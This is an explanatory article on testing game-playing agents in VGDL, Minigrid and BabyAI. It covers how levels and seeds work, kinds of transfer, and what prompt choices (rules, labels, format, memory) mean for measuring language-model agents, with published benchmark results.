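# Testing game-playing agents on generated levels: VGDL, Minigrid, BabyAI and what they show about transfer

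## The games: VGDL, Minigrid and BabyAI

VGDL, Minigrid and BabyAI are environments for small two-dimensional games on a grid. AI researchers use them to test agents, which are programs that choose the actions in a game. VGDL (Video Game Description Language) is a language for describing arcade-style games in a few lines of text. Minigrid is a Python library of rooms and mazes with doors, keys and other objects. BabyAI is a set of tasks inside Minigrid in which the agent receives an instruction in simple English.

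With VGDL, Minigrid and BabyAI, researchers can easily make new levels by writing a text file or running a generator. This makes all three useful for studying transfer, the use in a new situation of something learned in an old one. An agent that has played a single level for long enough may have memorized a series of moves, and it can then score as well on that level as an agent that understands the game. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing them on a level neither has played.

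### VGDL and the GVGAI framework

VGDL grew out of a 2012 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where participants wanted a large and varied supply of games for testing general-purpose players. Ebner, Levine and colleagues point out in *Towards a Video Game Description Language* that the best-known existing language suited turn-based board games, had no good way to express moving enemies or chance, and needed three pages of code for tic-tac-toe. They meant the new descriptions for researchers and the software that runs the game, while the player was to work out the rules alone. Schaul's *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning* supplied the first working version in 2013, with a Python interpreter that turns a description into a playable game in under a second.

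A VGDL game consists of two text files, one for the rules and one for the layout, which is the starting arrangement of objects. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes into holes. It makes a good first example because *AtDELFI* (Green, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018), a paper on generating game tutorials, includes a version of about sixteen lines.

Its object list, the `SpriteSet`, has three entries. A `hole` is `Immovable`, a `box` is `Passive`, and the `avatar`, the piece the player steers, is a `MovingAvatar`. These type names refer to VGDL's ontology, a library of behaviors inside the interpreter. The description can be this short because the library already defines how a moving avatar moves. Walls are built into the language, so they need no entry.

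The `InteractionSet` contains the rules for collisions. Each line names two objects and an effect. Vellido, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2021) write in *Planning from Video Game Descriptions* that the first object undergoes the event and the second causes it.

| Rule | What happens in play |
|---|---|
| `avatar wall > stepBack` | An avatar that walks into a wall returns to the cell it came from. |
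| `box avatar > bounceForward` | An avatar that walks into a box pushes it one cell onward. |
| `box wall > undoAll` | If the push would drive the box into a wall, the engine cancels the whole move. |
| `box box > undoAll` | The engine also cancels a push into another box, so the player can move only one at a time. |
| `box hole > killSprite scoreChange=1` | The box vanishes into the hole and the player gains a point. |

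The `TerminationSet` has one line: the player wins when the number of boxes reaches zero. Last comes the character map, `LevelMapping`, in which `0` stands for a hole and `1` for a box. With `w` for a wall, `A` for the avatar and a dot for an empty cell, a layout file for this game could look like this:

```
wwwwwww
w..0..w
w.1...w
w..A10w
wwwwwww
```

The player can solve this level in seven moves, but can also easily make it unsolvable. If the player pushes the upper box left, it ends up against a wall with no hole along it, and no later push can free it. The description contains no losing condition, so the game continues with no way to win until some outside limit stops it.

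Rules can also change what an object is. Schaul's paper includes a game modeled on *The Legend of Zelda* in which touching a key turns one version of the avatar, without the key, into another that has it. The exit pushes the avatar back unless it has the key, in which case the exit gives way. The layout file shows where the key is but not that it matters, so a player must discover that by bumping into things or reading the rule file.

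GVGAI (General Video Game AI) is the software and competition that made VGDL a common test. Its developers rewrote Schaul's interpreter in Java because agents that plan ahead need to simulate the game quickly. Perez-Liebana's *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework* describes three other additions. The standard interface requires the agent to return an action within 40 milliseconds on every frame. The forward model is a function that lets the agent copy the current state and try an action on the copy. The collection of games had reached 140 for one player and 60 for two by July 2019, each with five layouts. The competition ends any unfinished game as a loss after 2,000 frames, so a game with a stuck box still ends.

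The competition began in 2014 with a planning track, in which agents have the forward model. Some later tracks removed the model, so agents had to learn from play, and others invited programs that generate layouts and rules. Agents in the playing tracks never receive the VGDL description. The final ranking uses ten secret games because competitions on a single known game had rewarded engineering for that game (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018, *General Video Game AI*).

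VGDL limits what such tests can cover. Every game needs an avatar, which makes *Tetris* awkward to write, and Perez-Liebana concedes that complex games and games people really enjoy are hard to make in it. The collection is probably better for testing agents on varied rules than on long or deep play.

### Minigrid

Minigrid began at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, mainly for graduate students who needed environments they could easily change. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes its world as a rectangular grid in which each tile is empty or holds one object. *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) lists the object types as wall, floor, lava, door, key, ball, box and goal. Each object has one of six colors. Color matters because a key unlocks a door of its own color. Stepping into lava normally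 ends the episode, which is one attempt at a layout from start to finish.

The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. Because it can move only in the direction it faces, it needs three actions to reach the tile behind it. Many actions do nothing in most situations. For example, picking up has no effect when there is no object in front of the agent.

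By default the agent sees a seven-by-seven square of tiles in the direction it faces, including the tile it stands on, but nothing behind walls or closed doors. For each tile it receives three integers, which encode the type of object, its color and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked. It also receives the direction it faces and a line of text stating the mission. An agent that turns its back on a key no longer sees it, so it needs some kind of memory to succeed in the larger mazes. The agent receives a reward only when it wins, and the reward shrinks with the number of steps taken.

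By default, the game responds to an action without any randomness. The environment builds the room with a random number generator, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence that the generator produces. Calling `reset(seed=42)` places the objects using that sequence, so the same seed always produces the same room. Calling `reset()` later without a seed continues the sequence and normally produces a different room. Most Minigrid environments generate a new room for each episode in this way, as *Rank the Episodes* (2021) notes.

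The Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers*, part of the library's documentation, includes a wrapper that cycles through a fixed list of seeds, which lets a researcher repeat the same configurations. With seeds 0 and 1, the agent alternates between two configurations.

Different seeds can give the same layout, though, because a seed only affects what the generator randomizes. The Minigrid paper's example generator builds the outer walls, puts the goal in a corner and places the agent at random. On a five-by-five grid, the agent can start in eight cells and face four directions, so even a million seeds would produce at most 32 distinct starts.

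Researchers also disagree about whether a new seed makes a new task. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) uses five Minigrid environments with two seeds each, 860 and 861, and counts these as ten tasks. Others would count them as five tasks with two layouts each.

### BabyAI

BabyAI adds language to Minigrid. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (*BabyAI*, 2018) built it to study how many examples an agent needs to learn to follow instructions, with the eventual goal of having a person do the teaching. Its environments now come with Minigrid, and the Farama Foundation maintains both.

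The instructions follow a small grammar with four commands: go to an object, pick it up, open a door, and put one object next to another. A description consists of an article, an optional color, a type and an optional location such as "on your left". The word "and" joins two commands that the agent may carry out in either order. A sentence may contain only one "then" or "after you", which joins two such groups in a fixed order.

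BabyAI's grammar allows 2.48 × 10^19 instructions, a published total that follows from its rules. Two articles, seven color choices (six colors or none) and five location choices give 70 descriptions for each type of object. There are four types, three of them movable, so "go to" has 280 forms, "pick up" 210, "open" 70, and "put next to" 210 × 280, or 58,800. That makes 59,360 possible commands. A group is either one command or two joined by "and", which gives 59,360 + 59,360², or about 3.52 × 10^9, groups. Pairing two groups in either of two ways gives 2 × (3.52 × 10^9)², or about 2.48 × 10^19, instructions.

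By the same arithmetic, about 96 percent of those sentences consist of four "put next to" commands in a row, so the number of sentences is a poor measure of difficulty. BabyAI involves far fewer skills than sentences, and the paper describes them with thirteen competencies.

Each of BabyAI's nineteen task families generates missions, which pair a starting layout with an instruction. Each family's missions call for a particular selection of thirteen competencies. Seven concern the grid: crossing a six-by-six room, ignoring irrelevant grey boxes, ignoring irrelevant objects of any kind, finding a way through a three-by-three maze of rooms, moving things that block the path, fetching a key when the instruction requires unlocking a door, and working out that a key is needed when the instruction doesn't say so. The other six concern language: the four commands, relative locations, and sequences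 of commands.

The last column of the table gives the success rate of a neural network that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained separately on each family, with a million demonstrations.

| Task family | Space | What it requires besides finding the way | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj | room | nothing; the room has one object | 100 |
| GoToRedBallGrey | room | ignoring grey boxes | 100 |
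| GoToRedBall | room | ignoring all other objects | 100 |
| GoToLocal | room | "go to" | 99.8 |
| PutNextLocal | room | "put next to" | 99.2 |
| PickupLoc | room | "pick up", relative locations | 99.4 |
| GoToObjMaze | maze | nothing more | 99.9 |
| GoTo | maze | "go to" | 99.4 |
| Pickup | maze | "pick up" | 99 |
| UnblockPickup | maze | "pick up", clearing the path | 99 |
| Open | maze | "open" | 100 |
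| Unlock | maze | "open", fetching the key | 98.4 |
| PutNext | maze | "put next to" | 98.8 |
| Synth | maze | all four commands, clearing the path, fetching keys | 97.3 |
| SynthLoc | maze | Synth's skills and relative locations | 97.9 |
| GoToSeq | maze | "go to", sequences | 95.4 |
| SynthSeq | maze | SynthLoc's skills and sequences | 87.7 |
| GoToImpUnlock | maze | "go to", inferring the need for a key | 87.2 |
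| BossLevel | maze | all thirteen competencies | 77 |

The paper counts a family as solved at 99 percent, and the network solved eleven of the nineteen. The number of competencies is a rough guide to difficulty at best, since GoToImpUnlock requires six and Synth requires ten, yet the network did worse on GoToImpUnlock. GoToImpUnlock also has the longest demonstrations, at 110 steps on average. A family's name can also mislead. GoToObj gives a "go to" instruction, but the room has only one object, so an agent can win every time without reading it.

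The platform also includes a verifier, which checks whether the agent's actions have fulfilled the instruction. For "go to a red door", it accepts any red door. A scripted bot stands in for the human teacher and provides the demonstrations. The bot receives the instruction already parsed and keeps a stack of subgoals, such as exploring, going next to an object or opening a door. If a locked door blocks the way to a ball, the bot adds finding the key to the top of the stack, completes that subgoal, and returns to the ball. It also records which cells it has seen, so that it uses only information an explorer could have. The bot does not learn; its skill comes from its programmers' knowledge of the tasks.

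VGDL and BabyAI define "level" differently. In VGDL a level is one layout, so "five levels" means five arrangements of objects under one set of rules, while in BabyAI a level is formally a distribution of missions, so "nineteen levels" means nineteen generators. "The agent succeeded on a new level" can therefore mean that it handled a new arrangement of objects or a kind of task it had never been trained on. The terms *layout* and *task family* distinguish these two meanings.

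### Three kinds of transfer

An agent can transfer what it has learned to a new layout with the same rules, a level with added rules, or a different game that uses the same abstract skill.

In Sokoban, a new layout changes only the block of characters that describes the level, and the sixteen lines of rules stay the same. In the 2017 GVGAI learning track, agents practiced on three layouts of a game and the organizers scored them on the other two. Scores can fall between practice and test for reasons other than failed transfer. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models two sets of Sokoban puzzles with identical rules, one made by a generator and one by human designers. Gemini-3-flash won 68 percent of its runs on the generated set and 4 percent on the human-designed set, while o3-mini won 52 percent and zero. The models had no practice phase and read the rules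 afresh at every step, so most of the gap must come from the puzzles, and the human-designed ones generally need longer plans. If a trained agent had practiced on the generated set and been tested on the human-designed set, the same gap would have looked like a failure to generalize.

New layouts can also introduce new objects. Perez-Liebana shows two layouts for *Aliens*, a version of *Space Invaders*, that share a rule file. One has a portal that releases blue aliens, and the other has a faster portal that releases green ones. An agent trained only on the first layout would first encounter green aliens in the test.

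Adding a rule is easy in VGDL. Suppose a researcher inserts `avatar hole > killSprite` into Sokoban, along with a line that ends the game in a loss when no avatar remains. What the player knew about pushing boxes still holds, but walking across a hole now kills the avatar. The test can keep the same layout, so any change in behavior comes from the rule.

BabyAI is less clear-cut, because the engine's rules are the same in all nineteen families. Keys unlock doors even in GoToObj, where no mission needs one. An agent that moves from Open to Unlock meets the rule about keys for the first time, though the rule was already in the game. Whether a level "adds rules" therefore depends on what the agent met before, so a researcher needs a record of its training to decide. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues tried training on simpler BabyAI families before harder ones, with mixed results.

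Transfer to a different game is the hardest kind to demonstrate. Schaul's Zelda-like game and a locked room in Minigrid both reward fetching the key first, but they differ so much in appearance, controls and field of view that little besides that plan could carry over. The GVGAI planning competition doesn't quite test this kind of transfer, even though its games are secret, because an agent with a forward model can search each new game from scratch. A win then reflects a good general method, whether or not the agent kept anything from earlier games.

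A small study in the Minigrid paper comes closer. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained a network to go to a named object in Minigrid, then transferred parts of it to the same task in Miniworld, a sister library with a first-person 3D view. They measured the area under the reward curve over 200,000 training steps, relative to a network trained from scratch. The best of twelve variants gained about 4 percent, with a standard deviation of 3. Every variant that transferred the part that selects actions did worse than training from scratch. Five people who played a navigation task in Minigrid first averaged a reward of 0.87 in Miniworld, compared with 0.90 for five who started in Miniworld. The human groups are too small to support a conclusion, but neither result suggests that a shared task is enough for a large benefit.

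### Kinds of agent

A reinforcement learning agent usually starts with no knowledge of the game. It plays many episodes, and its learning algorithm adjusts a neural network so that actions leading to reward become more likely. In the BabyAI experiments, reinforcement learning needed between 903,000 and 1,114,000 episodes to solve GoToLocal, a single-room level. Imitation learning, which trains the network to copy the bot's demonstrations, needed 148,000 to 193,000. The network's weights store what the agent has learned, and a researcher can freeze them before a test to prevent further learning.

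Search agents need no training. They use the simulator to try sequences of actions on copies of the current state, then play the first action of the most promising sequence. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known method, runs more of its trials on branches that have gone well. Even with a perfect simulator, the time limit makes planning difficult. According to Perez-Liebana, the winners of the single-player planning contests from 2014 to 2018 won between 35.8 and 63.8 percent of their games, with a different set of games in each contest.

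When a language model chooses the actions, the results depend heavily on the harness, the software that turns the game into text and the model's reply into a move. In the main setup of Li and colleagues, each prompt contains the grid as characters, a key to the symbols, the avatar's position, the available actions and the VGDL rules in English, but no record of earlier moves. Each step uses roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or 8,000 for models that reason at length before answering. Adding a history of up to 20,000 tokens did little to improve the results. This agent is told the rules that GVGAI's competitors had to discover, so it depends on an accurate translation of them. Such a translation can easily go wrong. The paper's example renders `avatar key > killSprite` as the key disappearing, although by VGDL's convention that line removes the avatar. The mistake is probably in the example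 and not in the software.

In a program-writing agent, a language model or another learning method uses observations from play to write a world model, a program that predicts how the game responds to each action. A planner then searches for a winning sequence inside that program, much as a search agent does inside the real simulator. Vellido and colleagues built the planning half, with the rules supplied as a VGDL description. Their system uses hand-written templates to translate the description into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and passes it to an existing planner. The translation leaves out chance, so a separate module compares the predicted state with the actual one during play and triggers a new plan when they differ. A program-writing agent has to learn the rules from its own experience, and it can use the same kind of mismatch as evidence that a line of its program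 needs rewriting.

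## Deciding what the agent is shown, and what the test then measures

A language model that reads a game's rules in its prompt and a program-writing agent that works them out from play can both win the same layout, but their wins are evidence of different abilities. The test designer has to decide whether to tell the agent the rules; whether to identify objects by names such as "key" or only by color; whether to give the agent text, a grid of symbols or a picture; and whether to let it remember earlier steps.

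### One room with a key and an exit

*Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) includes the VGDL code for a small game that illustrates the differences. The game has three collision rules besides the rule for walls, which is the same as in Sokoban.

| Rule | What happens in play |
|---|---|
| `nokey key > transformTo stype=withkey scoreChange=1 killSecond=True` | The avatar turns into a version that carries the key, the key disappears, and the player gains a point. |
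| `exit nokey > stepBack` | The exit stays shut for an avatar without the key. |
| `exit withkey > killSprite scoreChange=2` | The exit disappears for an avatar with the key, and the player gains two points. |

The player wins when no exit remains. A layout could look like this, with `k` for the key and `e` for the exit:

```
wwwwwww
w..k..w
w.....w
wA...ew
wwwwwww
```

The exit is four moves away in a straight line, and the route by way of the key takes eight.

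| Choice | Easier version | Harder version | What the harder version adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The prompt explains that the exit opens only for an avatar with the key. | The prompt lists only the actions. | The agent must discover that the key matters. |
| Labels | The cells read `nokey`, `key` and `exit`. | The cells are blue, yellow and green. | The agent can't draw on what it knows about keys and exits. |
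| Format | Text, with one entry per cell | A picture of the room | The agent must work out which cell each object occupies. |
| Memory | The prompt includes earlier steps. | The prompt contains only the current room. | The agent must choose from what it sees now. |

If the test designer picks the easier option for everything the agent is shown, the agent only has to plan a route. Hiding the rules changes what counts as a mistake. An agent that walks to the exit, finds it shut and then fetches the key has run a sensible experiment, even though it needs a few more moves than one that was shown the rule.

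Labels can reveal what the prompt leaves out. The avatar is labeled `nokey` in the code until it picks up the key, so an agent that sees this label has a strong hint about what to do.

Memory hardly matters here for an agent that knows the rules, because the avatar's label changes when it gets the key and the current screen shows everything else the agent needs. If the agent doesn't know the rules, it can't learn from its own play without memory. It may find the exit shut, lose that information at the next step, and try the exit again.

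The layout can also defeat the purpose of the test. In the easiest of the five layouts that Jiwatode and colleagues made for this game, the key lies directly between the avatar and the exit, so an agent that knows nothing about keys can win by moving right three times.

### Telling the agent the rules

Some agents gain more than others from being told the rules. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) built puzzles in which the agent draws a path across a grid and hidden rules decide which paths are valid. They ran two models on eight games, five times each, with three prompts: the ordinary prompt, one with general advice on experimenting, and one with a card that stated the game's rules. The advice and the card were the same length, and both explained the controls. The score, out of 100, covers the first five levels and compares the agent's number of actions with that of people who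 did not know the rules.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | General advice | Rule card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

With the card, Opus 5 solved all five levels in all 40 runs, so its difficulty with the ordinary prompt was mostly in finding the rules. Qwen3.8-27B did almost as badly when given the rules as when they were hidden, so its low score without them is not good evidence about its ability to discover rules.

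A model can also know a rule but fail to apply it to a board because it can't find the relevant cells. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) showed models a Sokoban position and one move, and asked which of five outcomes would follow. Given the position as a text grid, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct answered 28.7 percent of questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When the question stated what the next two cells in front of the player contained, it answered 98.3 percent correctly.

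Researchers also mean different things by hidden rules, so some agents have more to discover than others. In *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of games for testing discovery, the prompt gives the number of levels, the lives, the remaining steps and the legal actions, and human players get the same information. The ordinary prompt in Ning and colleagues' puzzles explains what submitting and resetting do, but the agent has to find out which action moves it in which direction.

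### Names, grids and pictures

Ning and colleagues usually give the agent a board of text symbols with a legend. They also tested a version that replaced this board with the raw 64-by-64 grid of pixel values and kept everything else the same. On 17 games with hidden rules, Opus 5 scored 30.6 with the labeled board and 30.3 with the raw grid. Its predecessor Opus 4.8 fell from 22.8 to 11.0, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 fell from 24.6 to 8.7. The change reversed the ranking of Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, putting Opus 4.8 ahead.

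This is close to a test of names against bare colors, but the raw grid does more than remove the labels. It is also much larger than the board it depicts, so the agent must work out where one cell ends and the next begins. A cleaner comparison would keep the text board and replace each name with an arbitrary letter.

Zhang and colleagues ran a well-controlled comparison of text and images. They gave seven models the same 225 Sokoban puzzles and a set of mazes, once as text and once as an image. The models made at most three moves before seeing the new board. The table shows the share of boards that each of four models solved.

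| Model | Sokoban, image (%) | Sokoban, text (%) | Maze, image (%) | Maze, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1 | 84.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 5.8 | 32.4 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.4 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 65.8 |

The format made little difference for the two strongest models but a large one for the smaller models, more so in the maze than in Sokoban. InternVL3.5-8B fails at Sokoban in either format, so its two scores there can't differ much, but in the easier maze it clearly does worse with images. A hard puzzle can therefore hide a model's difficulty in reading the board from an image.

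The trouble seems to lie mainly in counting rows and columns. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the right coordinates for a marked cell in 23 percent of images, and in 75 percent once Zhang and colleagues printed row and column numbers along the border. Adding these labels also raised its Sokoban success rate from 5.8 to 18.7 percent. Even GPT-6.1 located only 43 percent of cells in mazes drawn in flat colors without grid lines, and 89 percent with the labels added. Grid games are commonly drawn as flat colored squares, so it is worth checking whether an agent can locate cells before blaming its planning.

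Conclusions about format go out of date quickly. *VisGym* (January 2026) reported that GPT-5's success rate on four puzzles was often three to four times as high with text as with images. By November, Zhang and colleagues found a gap of only four points for GPT-6.1 on Sokoban, though they used different puzzles.

People tend to do better with pictures than with symbolic text. In a pilot reported in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), participants scored 0.81 on a pattern-completion test with pictures and about 0.44 on a version in symbolic text. Giving people and language models the same text therefore puts the people at a disadvantage.

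### Memory and the field of view

A record of earlier steps can stand in for missing rules. *Gym-V* (2026) compares three prompts on four games: the current observation alone, the observation with recent history, and both of these plus the rules. Adding history without rules worked much better than the observation alone. It nearly matched the prompt with rules in *2048* and *FrozenLake*, and beat it in *Minesweeper*. The paper takes this as a sign that the model infers the rules from experience. But these are famous games, and a few steps of history may just help the model recognize which one it is playing. Testing on a newly written VGDL game would rule out that explanation.

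An agent with a partial view like Minigrid's needs memory even if it knows the rules, but the harness can store what the agent has seen. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), the harness redraws the grid after every move and marks unknown cells with a question mark, so the model doesn't have to remember which areas it has explored.

Other researchers show the agent the whole grid to avoid the issue. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this as one reason for its full view, and notes that language models, including frontier ones, needlessly revisited the same areas when they saw only part of a grid. A full view makes route planning easier to study, but doesn't test whether the agent would have remembered the key.

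### Language models on GVGAI's games

The main setup of the GVGAI-LLM benchmark uses the easier option for rules, labels and format, but the harder one for memory. A win shows that the model can turn stated rules into good moves, but not that it could have found those rules itself.

Li and colleagues ran only one model, GPT-4o-mini, on all 118 games. It played 540 layouts twice each, won about 10 percent of its runs, and never won on 477 of the layouts. They then used its results to pick six games of varying difficulty, on which they compared nine language models with three search agents and two reinforcement learning agents. Each figure below is the percentage of wins in 25 runs, five on each of five layouts. The table leaves out one language model, Llama-3.2-90b, which won none of its runs.

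| Agent | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | Sokoban, generated | Sokoban, human-designed | Zelda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 0 | 44 | 52 | 0 | 72 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 16 | 0 | 36 | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 80 | 0 | 96 | 68 | 4 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-405b | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
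| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 56 | 24 | 64 |
| OLETS (search) | 100 | 56 | 68 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 100 | 28 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 24 |
| RHEA (search) | 100 | 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 36 |
| DQN (reinforcement learning) | 56 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 64 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

The best language model, Gemini-3-flash, did better than every search agent on Escape and the generated Sokoban puzzles, and equaled the best of them on Zelda. Boulderdash has large caves to dig through, fast enemies, and boulders that can block the way permanently if the player digs under them in the wrong order. No language model won any of its 25 runs on this game, and both reinforcement learning agents also failed, while the search agent OLETS won 56 percent of its runs.

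The agents tested on Boulderdash had different resources, so the language models' poor results don't show that they can't plan in it. A search agent can dig under a boulder in a copy of the game and see what falls. The language models had the rules in words but no simulator, and the reinforcement learning agents had practice, with standard settings not tuned for these games. Agents that could try out moves in advance did better, but the results don't show how a language model would do with the same simulator.

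The missing history may also have caused some of the models' losses. Li and colleagues found that the avatar's longest stretch without moving averaged 137 steps in lost runs and 14 in won runs. Without history, a model that walks into a wall sees the same prompt at the next step, so it has no reason to try something else. But those averages combine runs with and without history, so they don't isolate the effect of the missing history.

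Li and colleagues repeated the test on six of the models with history included. Scores on Boulderdash stayed at zero, but on other games they moved in both directions. On generated Sokoban, o3-mini fell from 52 to 16 percent, while Llama-3.2-90b rose from 0 to 52 percent on Aliens. The researchers advise treating all these differences as noise because none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But they compared each layout separately, with five runs against five, which is too few to detect even a large effect reliably. Llama's overall rise on Aliens, from 0 wins in 25 runs to 13 in 25, is very unlikely to be chance, though the runs cover only five layouts. History therefore probably matters for some combinations of model and game.

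When the avatar picked up a key, its label changed to `withkey`. Some models, including Gemini-pro, treated `withkey` as an unrelated new object and responded as if the avatar had vanished. Others, including o3-mini, handled the label change correctly.

All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores shouldn't be taken as the state of the art in December 2026. Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, above 80 percent on Sokoban, are a better guide to current models, although their puzzles have at most three boxes and come from a different generator. Longer plans are still difficult. When GPT-6.1 had to give its whole solution at once, from an image, its success rate fell from 79 percent with one box to 45 percent with three.

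### Navigation on its own

Boulderdash mixes so many difficulties that it helps to have games with fewer. In July 2026, Jiwatode and colleagues published a study using three games with no enemies or hazards: a maze the agent walks through to reach an exit, the key-and-exit game, and a game with two colored keys and matching doors. Each game has five layouts, which grow from six by six cells to ten by ten and become more maze-like. The agents were four versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

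A preliminary test checked whether the models could locate themselves. The researchers moved the avatar to ten random empty cells in each layout, described the grid in words, and asked the model for the avatar's coordinates along with the next move. The smallest model failed entirely. Larger models gave exact coordinates more often, and the largest did so much more often in thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Models that gave poor coordinates didn't always play badly, perhaps because an agent can get by knowing only that the exit is somewhere below and to the right.

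In play, the average win rate fell from about 40 percent on the easiest layouts to 27, 25, 19 and finally 12 percent on the hardest. These averages cover all four models and every setting, including a 0.6-billion-parameter model that almost never won. They confirm that the layouts get harder, but don't show how well any particular agent plays.

Thinking mode made the largest difference. It raised the overall win rate from 8 to 43 percent, and that of the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, from 14 to 70 percent. The average time per step rose from half a second to 86 seconds. With thinking on, only 76 percent of the largest model's runs finished, meaning they reached a win, a loss or a timeout, compared with 98 percent without it. The model therefore won about 92 percent of the runs it finished with thinking on. Most of its failures probably came from repetitive reasoning or answers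 the software couldn't read, which are problems of reliability more than of navigation.

The study also tested giving the models more help with the rules. All prompts included an English description, and half also included a structured list of causes and effects. The list barely changed the overall win rate, which was 24.6 percent without it and 25.0 percent with it.

One of the reported weaknesses depends on whether the test counts points or wins. In the game with colored keys, agents often walked straight to the goal and ignored the keys and doors. The researchers see this as difficulty in handling several objectives. But an agent only has to reach the goal to win, and in the easiest layout the doors don't block the way, so an agent that goes straight there still wins, with a lower score.

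### Tests of single abilities

*LLM-BABYBENCH* (Choukrani, Malek and colleagues, 2025) tests the parts of playing separately, using three tasks. It turns 16 of BabyAI's 19 task families into text and gives the models a full view of the grid. It leaves out the other three families, including Unlock and GoToImpUnlock, because its version could generate unsolvable missions.

In Predict, the model gets a starting grid and a list of actions, and must predict the agent's final position and direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of seven models from 2024 and 2025, fell from 97.5 percent correct on easy families to 82.5 percent on very hard ones. GPT-4o also scored 97.5 percent on the easy families but only 61 percent on the very hard ones.

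In Plan, the model must give a complete list of actions that brings the agent next to a given object, and the software then carries out the list. The best models succeeded about 80 percent of the time in small grids. None reached 50 percent in medium or large grids, and the best result in the largest, with up to 180 obstacles, was about 20 percent. These rates are rough because each size had only five seeds.

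In Decompose, the model provides subgoals, such as going next to a key and picking it up, and a scripted bot carries them out. The bot can add missing subgoals under one score but not under another. When the bot couldn't add subgoals, every model scored zero on missions that needed ten or more beyond a literal reading of the instruction. Simple missions require much less of the model, since it can copy a ball's coordinates from the prompt into a "go next to" subgoal.

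These tasks help show why an agent fails. A model that can't predict where three left turns leave it will have trouble planning a route. But the model has to answer without seeing the result of any action, while an agent in a real episode can misjudge a turn, look at the next screen and correct itself. A poor Plan score may therefore understate how well the model would play. The score also doesn't measure exploration, because the model already sees the whole grid.

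Zhang and colleagues tested whether improving one ability improves play. They trained only the vision part of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to read boards. Its accuracy in locating cells rose from 23 to 91 percent, and its Sokoban success from images rose from 5.8 to 20.4 percent. The same kind of training brought a related model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, to 100 percent on locating cells, but it solved at most one of the 225 puzzles. Further training on the outcomes of single moves raised its accuracy at predicting them to 84 percent. It still solved none because it couldn't keep track of the position over several moves, and solving the puzzles required all three abilities.

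Researchers have also tested the ability to infer rules separately from play. Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026), in *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, gave language models ten-frame recordings from nine GVGAI games and asked for the VGDL code. The models either wrote the code directly or first drew up a causal model, a structured account of what affects what. The prompts ranged from the recording alone to a nearly complete file missing only the collision rules and ending conditions. Four language models then judged which version was closer to the real rules.

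The judges usually preferred the code that came from a causal model. When Qwen3-8B wrote the code, they did so in 67 to 81 percent of comparisons, with the highest figure coming from Qwen3-8B judging its own work. With the nearly complete file, however, they preferred the directly written code in 62.5 percent of comparisons. These comparisons are relative, so the preferred version may still describe a game that nobody can win.

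The study's other main measure, the similarity of the two texts, has the same weakness. In the key-and-exit game, changing `exit withkey` to `exit nokey` in the last rule alters only one word but lets the player leave without the key. The recording may also lack the evidence needed to infer the correct rule. If the player fetches the key and goes straight to the exit, no frame shows that the exit would have stayed shut without it. An agent that acts can check by trying the exit without the key, but a model given a fixed recording cannot. The researchers call for better measures, and an obvious one would be whether a planner using the inferred rules wins the real game.

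### Accurate predictions and lost games

The usual way to check a world model is to compare its predictions with what happens, but this can miss the error that matters. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied programs that simulate board games. The standard test for these is to play random games and accept the program if it predicts every transition correctly. Aguilar Martín took a small chess-like game and added a rule that if the game reaches 100 moves, the player with more material wins. This rule decided about 2.5 percent of random games but roughly half of games between competent players.

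A program without the rule can pass the check and match the real game on more than 98 percent of the positions its planner visits. A planner using such a program scored 40.4 percent against an opponent with the full rules, counting draws as half, compared with 49.5 percent when both sides had the full rules. Each figure comes from 2,400 games. This program was handwritten to isolate the effect of one missing rule. When a language model wrote programs from the incomplete rules, nine of 20 passed the check, and planners using those nine scored 34.5 percent.

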